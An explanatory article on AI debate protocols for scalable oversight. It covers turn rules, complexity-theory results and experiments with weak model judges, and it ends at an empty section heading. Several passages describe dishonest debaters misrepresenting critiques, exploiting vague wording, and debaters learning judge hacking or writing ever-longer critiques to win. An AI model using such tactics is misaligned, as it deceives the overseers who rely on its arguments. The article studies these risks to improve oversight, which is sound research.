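# How turn-taking rules in AI debate affect a critic's ability to rebut false claims

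## What a debate protocol is and what its turn rules decide

Debate is an AI safety method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Much AI training relies on people rating what a system produces, and these ratings lose their value once an answer can hide a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system, as capable as the first and rewarded for winning, would have a reason to point the flaw out. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving et al. treat whether this holds in a given setting as a question for experiment. They also argue from complexity theory that debate could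 in principle let a limited judge decide problems far harder than those it can check unaided.

A debate protocol sets who argues what, who may speak when, what each side sees and how the judge decides. In the original game, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to the question, and each attacks where the other looks weakest. One exposed flaw is supposed to be enough to lose, even if the debater's other points stand. A debate can therefore be short enough for a judge to read, but much depends on who may speak when.

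The proposer ("generator" or "Alice" in some papers) is the debater who gives an answer and defends it. The critic, or "Bob", is the debater who examines that answer and may attack it. An honest critic argues only for what is true, whether or not that wins the debate.

### Who argues for what

In a debate with assigned positions, the designer picks two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and gives each debater one to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did this with pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. This suits an experiment because the experimenter knows which side should win, but it requires one debater in every debate to argue for something false. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so they let debaters choose what to argue for, including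 the same answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried an intermediate form called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer its own model would have given and the other must defend the opposite answer.

In proposer-critic debate, the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, but the critic's job can vary widely. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic is free to agree with the proposer and decides whether to do so before the speeches begin. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the critic's reward to rejection. If a share *r* of the judge's votes goes to the proposer, the proposer receives *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so a critic gives up reward when it concedes that a right answer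 is right.

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer without an opponent, though the judge can often question it. Researchers commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer in half of the runs, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, so it is not forced to argue for a false one, and the main difference from debate is the missing critic. One-sided advice is still dangerous in this setting because a consultant that has made an honest mistake will defend it as fluently as it would defend the truth, and a judge who rewards the argument reinforces the mistake.

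### Debate for a verdict and debate for training

Someone who needs to check an answer can run a debate and use the judge's decision. Debate can also be used to train models by reinforcement learning, which is the use Irving and colleagues had in mind. In this kind of training, a model produces outputs, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In self-play, a model learns by playing every role in a game against itself or copies of itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with self-play. A single model plays both proposer and critic, a fixed, weaker judge model gives eight independent verdicts on each debate, and their average is the reward.

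Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system need only state its answer, without a debate, so these training debates serve to improve its proposals. Whether debate is used for verdicts or for training is separate from how debaters get their positions. For instance, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters with assigned positions, while Elasky and colleagues ran proposer-critic debates only for verdicts.

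Turn rules matter more in training. Debaters who argue only once bring habits they learned elsewhere, so the rules affect only what the judge reads. Debaters in training adapt to the rules over thousands of debates. If the judge tends to believe long speeches, or whoever spoke last, debaters can learn to give long speeches or save their boldest accusation for the end. Winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Adaptation can also be useful, because a critic that expects a reply may learn to avoid accusations that the reply would refute. A count of the verdicts reversed by replies would not capture this benefit.

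### The rules a designer has to fix

A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker, and a round is one turn for each speaker who is due to speak. The designer has to settle:

- how many rounds there are, or what brings the debate to an end
- how long each turn may be, in time, words or characters
- whether the debaters speak one after the other or at the same time
- who has the last word
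- who controls the floor, meaning who may ask questions, choose the point under discussion, grant or refuse a turn, or close the debate

The number of rounds can change which side wins. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters giving holiday advice. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third, and Bali again after the fourth. Irving and colleagues propose letting the debate run until one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels certain earlier. Experimenters mostly fix the number of rounds in advance, which is simpler and limits the resources a debate uses, but can cut off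 an exchange at any of these points.

Speaking order determines what each debater can respond to. With sequential turns, the later speaker sees the earlier speaker's turn in the same round. With simultaneous turns, neither debater sees the other's turn until the next round. A rebuttal answers something the other side has already said, so with simultaneous turns neither debater can give one before the second round.

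The moderator decides who speaks and when. The judge often has this role, but a protocol can also follow a fixed schedule with no moderator, or give a debater part of the control. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, describes rules under which each side raises objections and the other side concedes or contests them. One contested objection then becomes the subject of the next round. The dishonest debater chose that objection, as a deliberately harsh test.

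| Rule | Carro and colleagues | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Barnes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Three turns per debater | One solution and one critique; a variant adds one rebuttal | Until a depth limit, or until nobody contests an objection |
| Length | 100 words per turn | 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques and rebuttals, no limit on the solution | 250 characters for each debater's argument and 250 for objections |
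| Order | Simultaneous | Sequential | Simultaneous |
| Last word | Both debaters at once | The critic, or the proposer in the variant with a rebuttal | Both debaters at once |
| Floor | Fixed schedule | Fixed schedule | Dishonest debater picks the objection to pursue |

### One false step under three sets of rules

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. The proposer answers 83, because 50 are divisible by 2, 33 are divisible by 3, and 50 + 33 = 83. Both counts are right, but adding them is a mistake because it counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice. The correct answer is 67. The critic is honest. The judge can follow any single sentence about this but would not have spotted the overlap.

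Under the shortest protocol (proposal, critique, verdict), the critic writes that the sum includes sixteen multiples of 6 twice and that the answer should be 67. Nobody can reply to the critique before the verdict. That does no harm here because the critique is true, but a false critique would also go unanswered, and the judge would have only its wording to go by. Where the judge rules on the final answer alone, as in the experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a bad step matters only if the answer is also wrong, so the critic has to show both the bad step and the wrong answer.

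If the protocol adds a rebuttal, the proposer can write: "The question says 'or'. A number divisible by both 2 and 3 qualifies, so 6 belongs in the count and the critic is wrong to take it out." Everything up to the last clause is true, but that clause misdescribes the critique, which removed only the second copy of 6. An honest critic sees the trick but has no turn left in which to point it out. It could have prevented the trick by adding a sentence to its critique, if the word limit allowed, but it cannot anticipate every evasion a proposer might find.

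If the critic gets a final turn, it can answer the rebuttal: "Six belongs in the count once. Try the numbers from 1 to 6: three are divisible by 2 and two by 3, which makes five, but only 2, 3, 4 and 6 qualify." The judge can easily check this, but the proposer now has no turn left to respond. If the critic also falsely claimed that the count of thirty-three should be thirty-four, the proposer couldn't correct it. The benefit of speaking when the other side can no longer answer is called the last-mover advantage. Adding another turn for the proposer would only give the advantage back to the proposer. Simultaneous final turns split the problem equally between the two sides but don't remove it, because any debate that ends leaves something unanswered.

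### The judge's two errors

A judge commits a false acceptance by accepting the wrong answer, 83, and a false rejection by rejecting the correct one, 67. The second error requires a mistaken or dishonest critic. For example, the proposer might give the correct calculation, 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, and the critic might object that it leaves out sixteen multiples of 6, which should be counted because they are divisible by 2. This objection is about as long as the true critique of 83 and can be stated as confidently. If the judge rules immediately after it, the proposer cannot explain that the subtraction removes only the duplicates.

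A critic's win rate is a poor measure of its quality. If a critic attacks a hundred proposals, seventy wrong and thirty right, and the judge believes every attack, the critic wins a hundred times. The judge accepts no wrong answers and scores 70 per cent accuracy, but it also rejects all thirty right answers, and its verdict carries no information because it never varies. Elasky and colleagues avoid plain accuracy because a judge who defaults to one verdict can score well on it. They use macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, each accounting for both missed cases and false alarms. This judge gets about 0.82 on the wrong answers and zero on the right ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. The effect on training would be worse than that score indicates, because the proposer would get no reward whatever it wrote and so would have no incentive to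 prefer right answers.

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error for training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward. That ranking is reasonable as long as right answers still win clearly more often than wrong ones, which is impossible if the critic always wins.

### Three positions on restricting turns

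One position is that short turns give the honest critic too little room to respond, because a misleading sentence can take longer to rebut than to write. Barnes and colleagues found it very difficult to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in 250 characters, and their dishonest debaters exploited the vagueness by claiming to have meant whatever was convenient at the time.

Others think word limits protect the judge. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did preliminary training runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and eventually won almost every debate. The researchers credit limits of up to 150 words with restoring the balance, but they concede that these limits can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

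The third position, which Elasky and colleagues base on their own experiments, is that turns after the first critique seldom change a verdict, so a single independent critique provides most of the benefit of debate with fewer resources. They limit this claim to debates held to reach a verdict and leave open how useful later turns might be in training.

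## How many exchanges a critic needs in theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast but limited computer program, give the debaters unlimited computing power, and assume they play as well as possible. Under these conditions, the number of turns determines which questions a debate can settle.

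The judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If the work grows with the square, a question twice as long takes four times the work. With exponential growth, a single extra digit can make the work several times greater.

### What each extra turn adds

Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions in the class P, which a polynomial-time program can solve. If a proposer gets one turn, the judge can answer questions in the class NP by checking the evidence the proposer offers. Evidence for a "yes" to these questions, such as an exam timetable without clashes, is quick to check even if it is very hard to find.

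The critic takes the second turn, and the judge now accepts an answer if some proposal withstands every possible critique. This condition is written ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x is the proposal, y is the critique, and H is the judge, who must say yes. The corresponding complexity class is Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the holiday example, the judge can't tell from the word "Alaska" alone whether a better destination exists. But if the judge can compare any two destinations, two turns are enough to find the best one, because a critic who knows of a better destination than the one proposed will name it.

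Each further turn adds a level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is how to play perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

| Turns before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class |
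|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| Proposal | Some proposal passes the judge's check | NP |
| Proposal, critique | Some proposal withstands every critique | Σ₂P |
| Proposal, critique, rebuttal | Some proposal has a successful rebuttal to every critique | Σ₃P |
| Polynomially many | The proposer can win whatever the critic does | PSPACE |

Nobody has proved that these classes differ, though most complexity theorists believe they do. If they do differ, no fixed number of turns is enough to settle every question. But the classes describe the hardest questions at each level, and a single critique can settle many others.

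### A false total for 1,024 numbers

Suppose a proposer claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,100, when the true total is 50,000. The judge can add up at most eight numbers. In each exchange, the proposer splits the disputed numbers in half and gives a total for each half, and the critic picks a half whose total is false. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers lie below a given limit.

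The two totals must add up to the total that the proposer is defending, which the judge can check with one addition. If the true totals are 24,900 and 25,100, the proposer might claim 24,900 and 25,200, or spread the error over both. It cannot give two true totals, because they would add up to 50,000 instead of the 50,100 it is defending. At least one total is therefore false, and the critic picks a half with a false total. The dispute shrinks to 512 numbers, then 256, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8. After seven exchanges, the judge adds up the last eight numbers and finds that the proposer's total for them is wrong. If the proposer had been honest, the last eight numbers would have matched their stated total whichever halves the critic picked.

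The judge does 14 additions, compared with 1,023 for adding up the whole list. Doubling the list adds only one exchange, so a list of about a million numbers needs 17.

If the rules stop the debate after three exchanges, 128 numbers are still in dispute, even though the critic has made the right choice each time. The judge cannot add up 128 numbers and has only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on. A debate about a true total could look the same at this point, so a judge who always accepts or always rejects the total in this situation will sometimes be wrong.

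Longer turns can make up for fewer exchanges. If the proposer gives totals for eight parts instead of two, three exchanges reduce the dispute to 128 numbers, then 16, then 2, and the judge never has to add more than eight numbers at a time. A designer who limits both the number of rounds and the length of turns may therefore rule out a debate that either limit alone would allow.

Irving and colleagues suggest that when a debate is too short to settle a question, the judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it can defend the admission. In their example, the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a game. Alice says that this is too few, and they play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has shown that the debate could not settle the question. The researchers warn that debate becomes useless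 if admitting ignorance always wins.

### When one critique is enough

The proposer could instead write down a running total after each of the 1,024 numbers. If the final total is false, at least one entry does not equal the previous entry plus the new number. The critic points to that entry, and the judge checks it with one addition. A single critique could also rebut the false count of 83 in the earlier example, because the faulty addition was visible. This method requires a long first turn, although the judge can skip most of it. It also works only if the proposer cannot change the record after the critic has spoken.

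Some arguments are too long to write down. For example, a proposer who recorded every step of counting the primes below a hundred-digit number would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. If each exchange instead halves the range in dispute, the debate reaches a single number after about 333 exchanges, and the judge can test that number.

This difference matters for proposals to copy human debating competitions. The post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends the rules of American policy debate, in which each team sets out its arguments in long opening speeches and may not add new ones in its rebuttals. Ethan Elasky objects in a comment that theoretical work on debate is mostly about exploring trees of arguments too large to list. He credits Beth Barnes with observing that a format in which each side must state its whole case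 at once is limited to the complexity class MA.

In the complexity class MA, short for Merlin and Arthur, Merlin has unlimited computing power and gives Arthur a written proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random numbers and accepting a small risk of error. The class is therefore close to NP. A patient judge could read and check all of a case that fits into a speech of polynomial length, so the critic saves the judge time but does not let the judge settle harder questions. In a tree-style debate, the proposer only has to spell out the sub-claims that the critic challenges, so the complete argument can be exponentially longer than the debate. Even so, according to Elasky, Barnes thinks the first debates used in practice may well be ones in which the proposer presents the whole case.

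### The 2018 experiment with digit images

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only the debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting to the judge, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a small neural network trained on randomly chosen pixels. A search program chose the debaters' moves, running 10,000 simulations before each one.

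In one version, the dishonest debater had to commit to a wrong digit before the first pixel. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows the judge's accuracy with random pixels and the honest debater's win rate, averaged over both speaking orders.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
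| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without a commitment, the dishonest debater could keep several wrong digits open and settle on whichever fit the pixels already revealed. Commitment raised the honest debater's win rate by 25 percentage points with four pixels, whereas adding two pixels without commitment raised it by only 15. The 15-point figure is rough because the researchers trained a separate judge for each number of pixels. Commitment also reduced the effect of speaking order. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 17 points when its opponent was uncommitted, but by only 3 points when its opponent was committed.

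The halving debate depends on the same principle. If the proposer could withdraw a subtotal after the critic attacked it and move the error to the other half, the dispute would never shrink.

Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting, never the empty background, and this rule worked against the honest debater. With six pixels and commitment, the successful lies were mostly false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the rule was probably the cause, because an honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by showing background where an 8 would have a stroke. More turns would not have allowed that rebuttal. The experiment also left out much of what a critic faces in a real debate, since the pixels were always genuine and a dishonest debater could mislead only by choosing which ones to show.

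### The work left for debaters and judge

Real debaters have limited computing power, but a critic in the prime-counting debate would need to know the true count for every range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest debater to polynomial time. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the debaters' work and the judge's are limited. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings are hidden, and counts how often the judge has to consult it.

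"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if a computation takes T steps, an honest debater can win with on the order of T log T steps, which is not much more than doing the computation itself, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In one version, the proposer states where the computation stood halfway through, the critic picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until a single step remains. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 exchanges. In another version, the proposer writes out the whole computation and the critic points to one mistake, so one critique is enough. Both versions need only a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is. For a legal contract, this would mean showing a human rater a fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

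These results apply only to questions with an argument that a person could check by reading it in full, not to the rest of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these questions arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where a model proposes a plan and justifies it at length.

The 2023 paper also covers human judgements that vary from person to person. In its example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the critic disagrees, it stops the debate there, and human raters judge that one study. The proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The critic intervenes only once, and the number of ratings does not grow with the length of the review, but that number can still be enormous. Even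 if the final answer is no more sensitive to error than a single judgement, the paper's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The researchers chose the formula's constants for a proof, so they are no guide to a practical design.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the fewest bits the judge must inspect, across the question and the transcript, to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. They prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

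Their method resembles the running total. The proposer writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation, and the critic gives the location of a false one. The judge reads that location, the disputed result and the two values it depends on. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The researchers give a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to a minimum than a guarantee, because any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input needs about that many, and a computation with a trillion steps raises the upper bound to 43. Both 20 and 43 bits are tiny compared with the length of the debate.

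The measure puts no limit on how long the debaters talk, and for the hardest questions they may still need polynomially many turns. The number of exchanges and the judge's workload are therefore separate quantities. To save the judge's time, a designer can let the debate run and have the critic direct the judge to one passage at the end, instead of cutting turns. The 2026 proofs again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so it is still unknown whether this works with real language models.

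### What the theory takes for granted

Irving and colleagues model a judge who has limited time but makes no mistakes about small claims. In the debate about 1,024 numbers, the judge checks each of the seven splits and the final total. If each of these eight checks has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 66 per cent. Extra exchanges make the last claim easier to check but give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards claims that the judge tends to get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites earlier work by Irving and Amanda Askell, who argued that debate helps only once the judge has reached a minimum level of ability.

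Addition is also an unusually convenient example, because a critic who finds a false subtotal has shown that something is wrong with the claim built on it. Evidence about most practical questions does not combine so neatly. Irving and colleagues say that focusing on one disputed part works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but may not give the right outcome in general.

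The theory also assumes optimal play, which training can only approximate. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues recommend asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If every statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, debate is not working as intended.

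The most important assumption for the critic is that it can tell which half is false. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding a flawed sub-claim may take far more computation than writing the argument that contains it, and obfuscated arguments exploit this. If a single wrong number causes the false total and the critic has to guess at each split, it has a 1 in 2 chance of choosing correctly each time and a 1 in 128 chance of choosing correctly all seven times. The judge would do just as well by adding up one of the 128 groups of eight numbers, chosen at random.

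Li and colleagues designed a protocol for a critic that cannot locate the error. Suppose a proposer argues that a claim is true because most published papers support it, and says that two thirds of them do. If most papers do not support the claim, the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic that picks one of the supposed supporting papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported one. If the proposer instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the proposer loses if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit.

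More exchanges help a critic that can recognise the false branch, but a critic that has to sample is less likely to reach the error with each further level of sub-claims. If the chance of staying on a false branch is 1 in 4 at each level, the critic has a 1 in 64 chance of still being on it after three levels and 1 in 1,024 after five, so the debate has to run many times to catch the error reliably. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better on such arguments.

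Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI models will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. They show that a judge can sometimes use one AI and no critic, provided the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the intermediate answers were wrong. The judge checks a random sample of those answers, and the smaller the share, the more checks are needed. If the conclusion can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of the answers, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks. The method fails for arguments in which every step matters, unless human judgement has a convenient mathematical structure. For example, one wrong number out of 1,024 makes an exact total false, and a random sample would probably miss it.

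## Choosing the number of rebuttal rounds

In theory, more rounds let a debate settle harder questions. With real language models, the designer must choose whether the judge decides after the proposer's answer and the critic's response, or the debaters continue. Extra rounds cost money and give the judge more to read. Their value also depends on how the designer uses the verdict. For a single verdict on a single answer, a rebuttal matters only if it changes the judge's mind. If the designer generates many answers and keeps the one the judge likes best, or trains a model on the judge's scores, the process favours answers that fool the judge. Rebuttals might expose such answers, or they might give the proposer another chance to persuade the judge.

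### Verdicts with and without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues measured how much of debate's benefit remained when they removed the rebuttals. They used five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems: Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, and gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Every debater solved more problems alone than its judge did, but the gap ranged from 8.5 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair (73.7 per cent against 65.2) to 50 points for the Gemini pair (62.5 against 12.5).

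The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic opened by saying whether it agreed and why. Two rounds of simultaneous speeches followed, and then the judge accepted or rejected the solution. In opening-only debate, the shortened version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. The researchers compared both versions with open consultancy and with showing the judge the solution alone.

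The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is 2A / (2A + E), where A is the number of right answers the judge accepts and E is the number of right answers it rejects plus the number of wrong answers it accepts. The formula for wrong answers is the same, except that A is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. Suppose a judge sees 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 65 of the right and 15 of the wrong. It has made 20 errors, so its F1 scores are 0.87 for right answers and 0.60 for wrong ones, and its macro-F1 is 0.73. If a critique helps it reject ten more wrong answers, its accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent and its macro-F1 rises to 0.88. Macro-F1 rises more than accuracy because wrong answers are less common but count for half of the score.

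Macro-F1 was 14.0 points higher under debate than under consultancy for both the larger Qwen pair and Gemini, and 15.7 points higher for Opus. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better in consultancy. Debate had no detectable effect on gpt-oss (+1.4 points) or the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2), although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

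The critic corrected different errors in different judges. Without a critic, the judge in the larger Qwen pair accepted too many wrong solutions. Seeing the critic's opening cut the share of wrong solutions it accepted by 35 percentage points and hardly changed its treatment of correct ones. Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself, and seeing the critic's opening raised the share of these it accepted by 33 percentage points.

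The table shows macro-F1 for all four formats. The maths results come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account of the same project that adds more than 700 competition problems.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
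| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

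In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, and the differences in macro-F1 were within the margin of error. Across all eight rows, removing the rebuttals never lowered macro-F1 by more than 2 points, and it raised it by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair on maths.

The gpt-oss result on maths shows why the choice of baseline matters. Full debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The proposer's one-sided defence in consultancy had misled the judge, and debate only made up that loss. Elasky and colleagues found much more false agreement in the consultancy transcripts than in those of the other formats.

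A commenter objected that macro-F1 could overstate debate's benefit, because a judge can score higher by dividing its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, judges who accepted solutions at random, as often as the real judges did, would have scored only about 1 point higher in debate than in consultancy. Accuracy was also higher in debate, by 7.6 points for this pair and by about 11 for Gemini and Opus.

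Rebuttals may have changed so little because the critic was free to agree. In the three responding pairings, the proposer's model solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, so a competent critic would have agreed in most debates, leaving little to dispute in the later speeches. When the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a wrong solution rather than attacked a right one, especially on the grid puzzles. A rebuttal lets the proposer answer a false accusation, but it cannot help when the critic has not objected, and these debaters could not change sides after the opening.

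Some verdicts changed for reasons that had little to do with the rebuttals' content. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of debates in which both debaters were right and the judge agreed with them after the opening but not after the full debate. The judge had typically made up a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake. The original prompt instructed the judge to work through an example and distrust the proposer's defence. With the simpler prompt, opening-only and full debates both scored 0.847.

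### When a judge benefits from a critique

Elasky and colleagues name two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. The judge must check the critique against the problem instead of taking the critic's word and summarising it.

To test how much the gap between critic and judge matters, they reran the larger Qwen pair's programming debates with a new judge, the 122B model that had acted as proposer and critic. When shown only the solution, the new judge scored 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the old one. In full debate it scored 0.837, almost the same as the old judge, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. In the pairings where debate failed, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.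 Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this common justification for debate does not predict where debate will help.

Extra text from a second speaker did not substitute for a critic. Adding a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended its own solution, raised macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

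Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge worked through the problem itself in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 per cent of cases when it saw only the solution and in 16 per cent when it also saw the critic's opening. For the smaller Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61 to 25 per cent. With rebuttals, the rates rose to 31 per cent for gpt-oss and 53 per cent for Qwen. The longer exchange seems to have prompted these judges to check more, but it did not noticeably improve their verdicts. The rise for gpt-oss could be partly noise, since each rate comes from fewer than 90 transcripts.

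A judge that works through the problem can still follow the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's view without scrutiny. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably also harder for the judge, which would explain part of the drop.

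Both conditions failed in the same two of the original five pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis because they tested so few pairings.

### Longer debates about a hidden text

Extra rounds have done measurable harm with weaker judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended assigned answers to a comprehension question about it. The judge had to answer the question without seeing the story, but a tool marked genuine quotations as verified, so the judge had some evidence it could trust. With three rounds of debate, the best model judge reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 54 per cent in consultancy and 48 per cent without help.

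Khan and colleagues then varied debate length from one to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge but did not improve, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments. Their debaters spoke simultaneously, so a debater needed at least three rounds to criticise its opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third.

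Their explanation is that weaker judges could not deliberate well over a longer exchange, and that the wrong debater became more persuasive to model judges as the rounds went on. They also blame the right debater for choosing poor quotations. In the debates that human judges got wrong, the right debater used evidence badly in 67 per cent of cases and did not properly answer its opponent in 26 per cent. It often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones, and extra rounds are of little use to an honest debater with nothing new to say.

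In another of their measurements, GPT-4-Turbo rated how persuasive each argument was. The wrong debater's ratings fell from round to round and the right debater's rose, which does not fit this explanation so well. Lies may therefore become more persuasive over time only to weaker judges.

Consultancy, by contrast, improved with more rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge deferred less to the consultant as it asked more questions. In debate, letting the judge comment or ask questions after each round did not change human judges' accuracy and made model judges less accurate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever it is unsure about.

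The models in this experiment are several generations old, and newer judges may cope better with long exchanges. But the smaller Qwen pair lost 5 points on maths, which suggests that weak judges can still have this problem.

### Selecting answers that survive a debate

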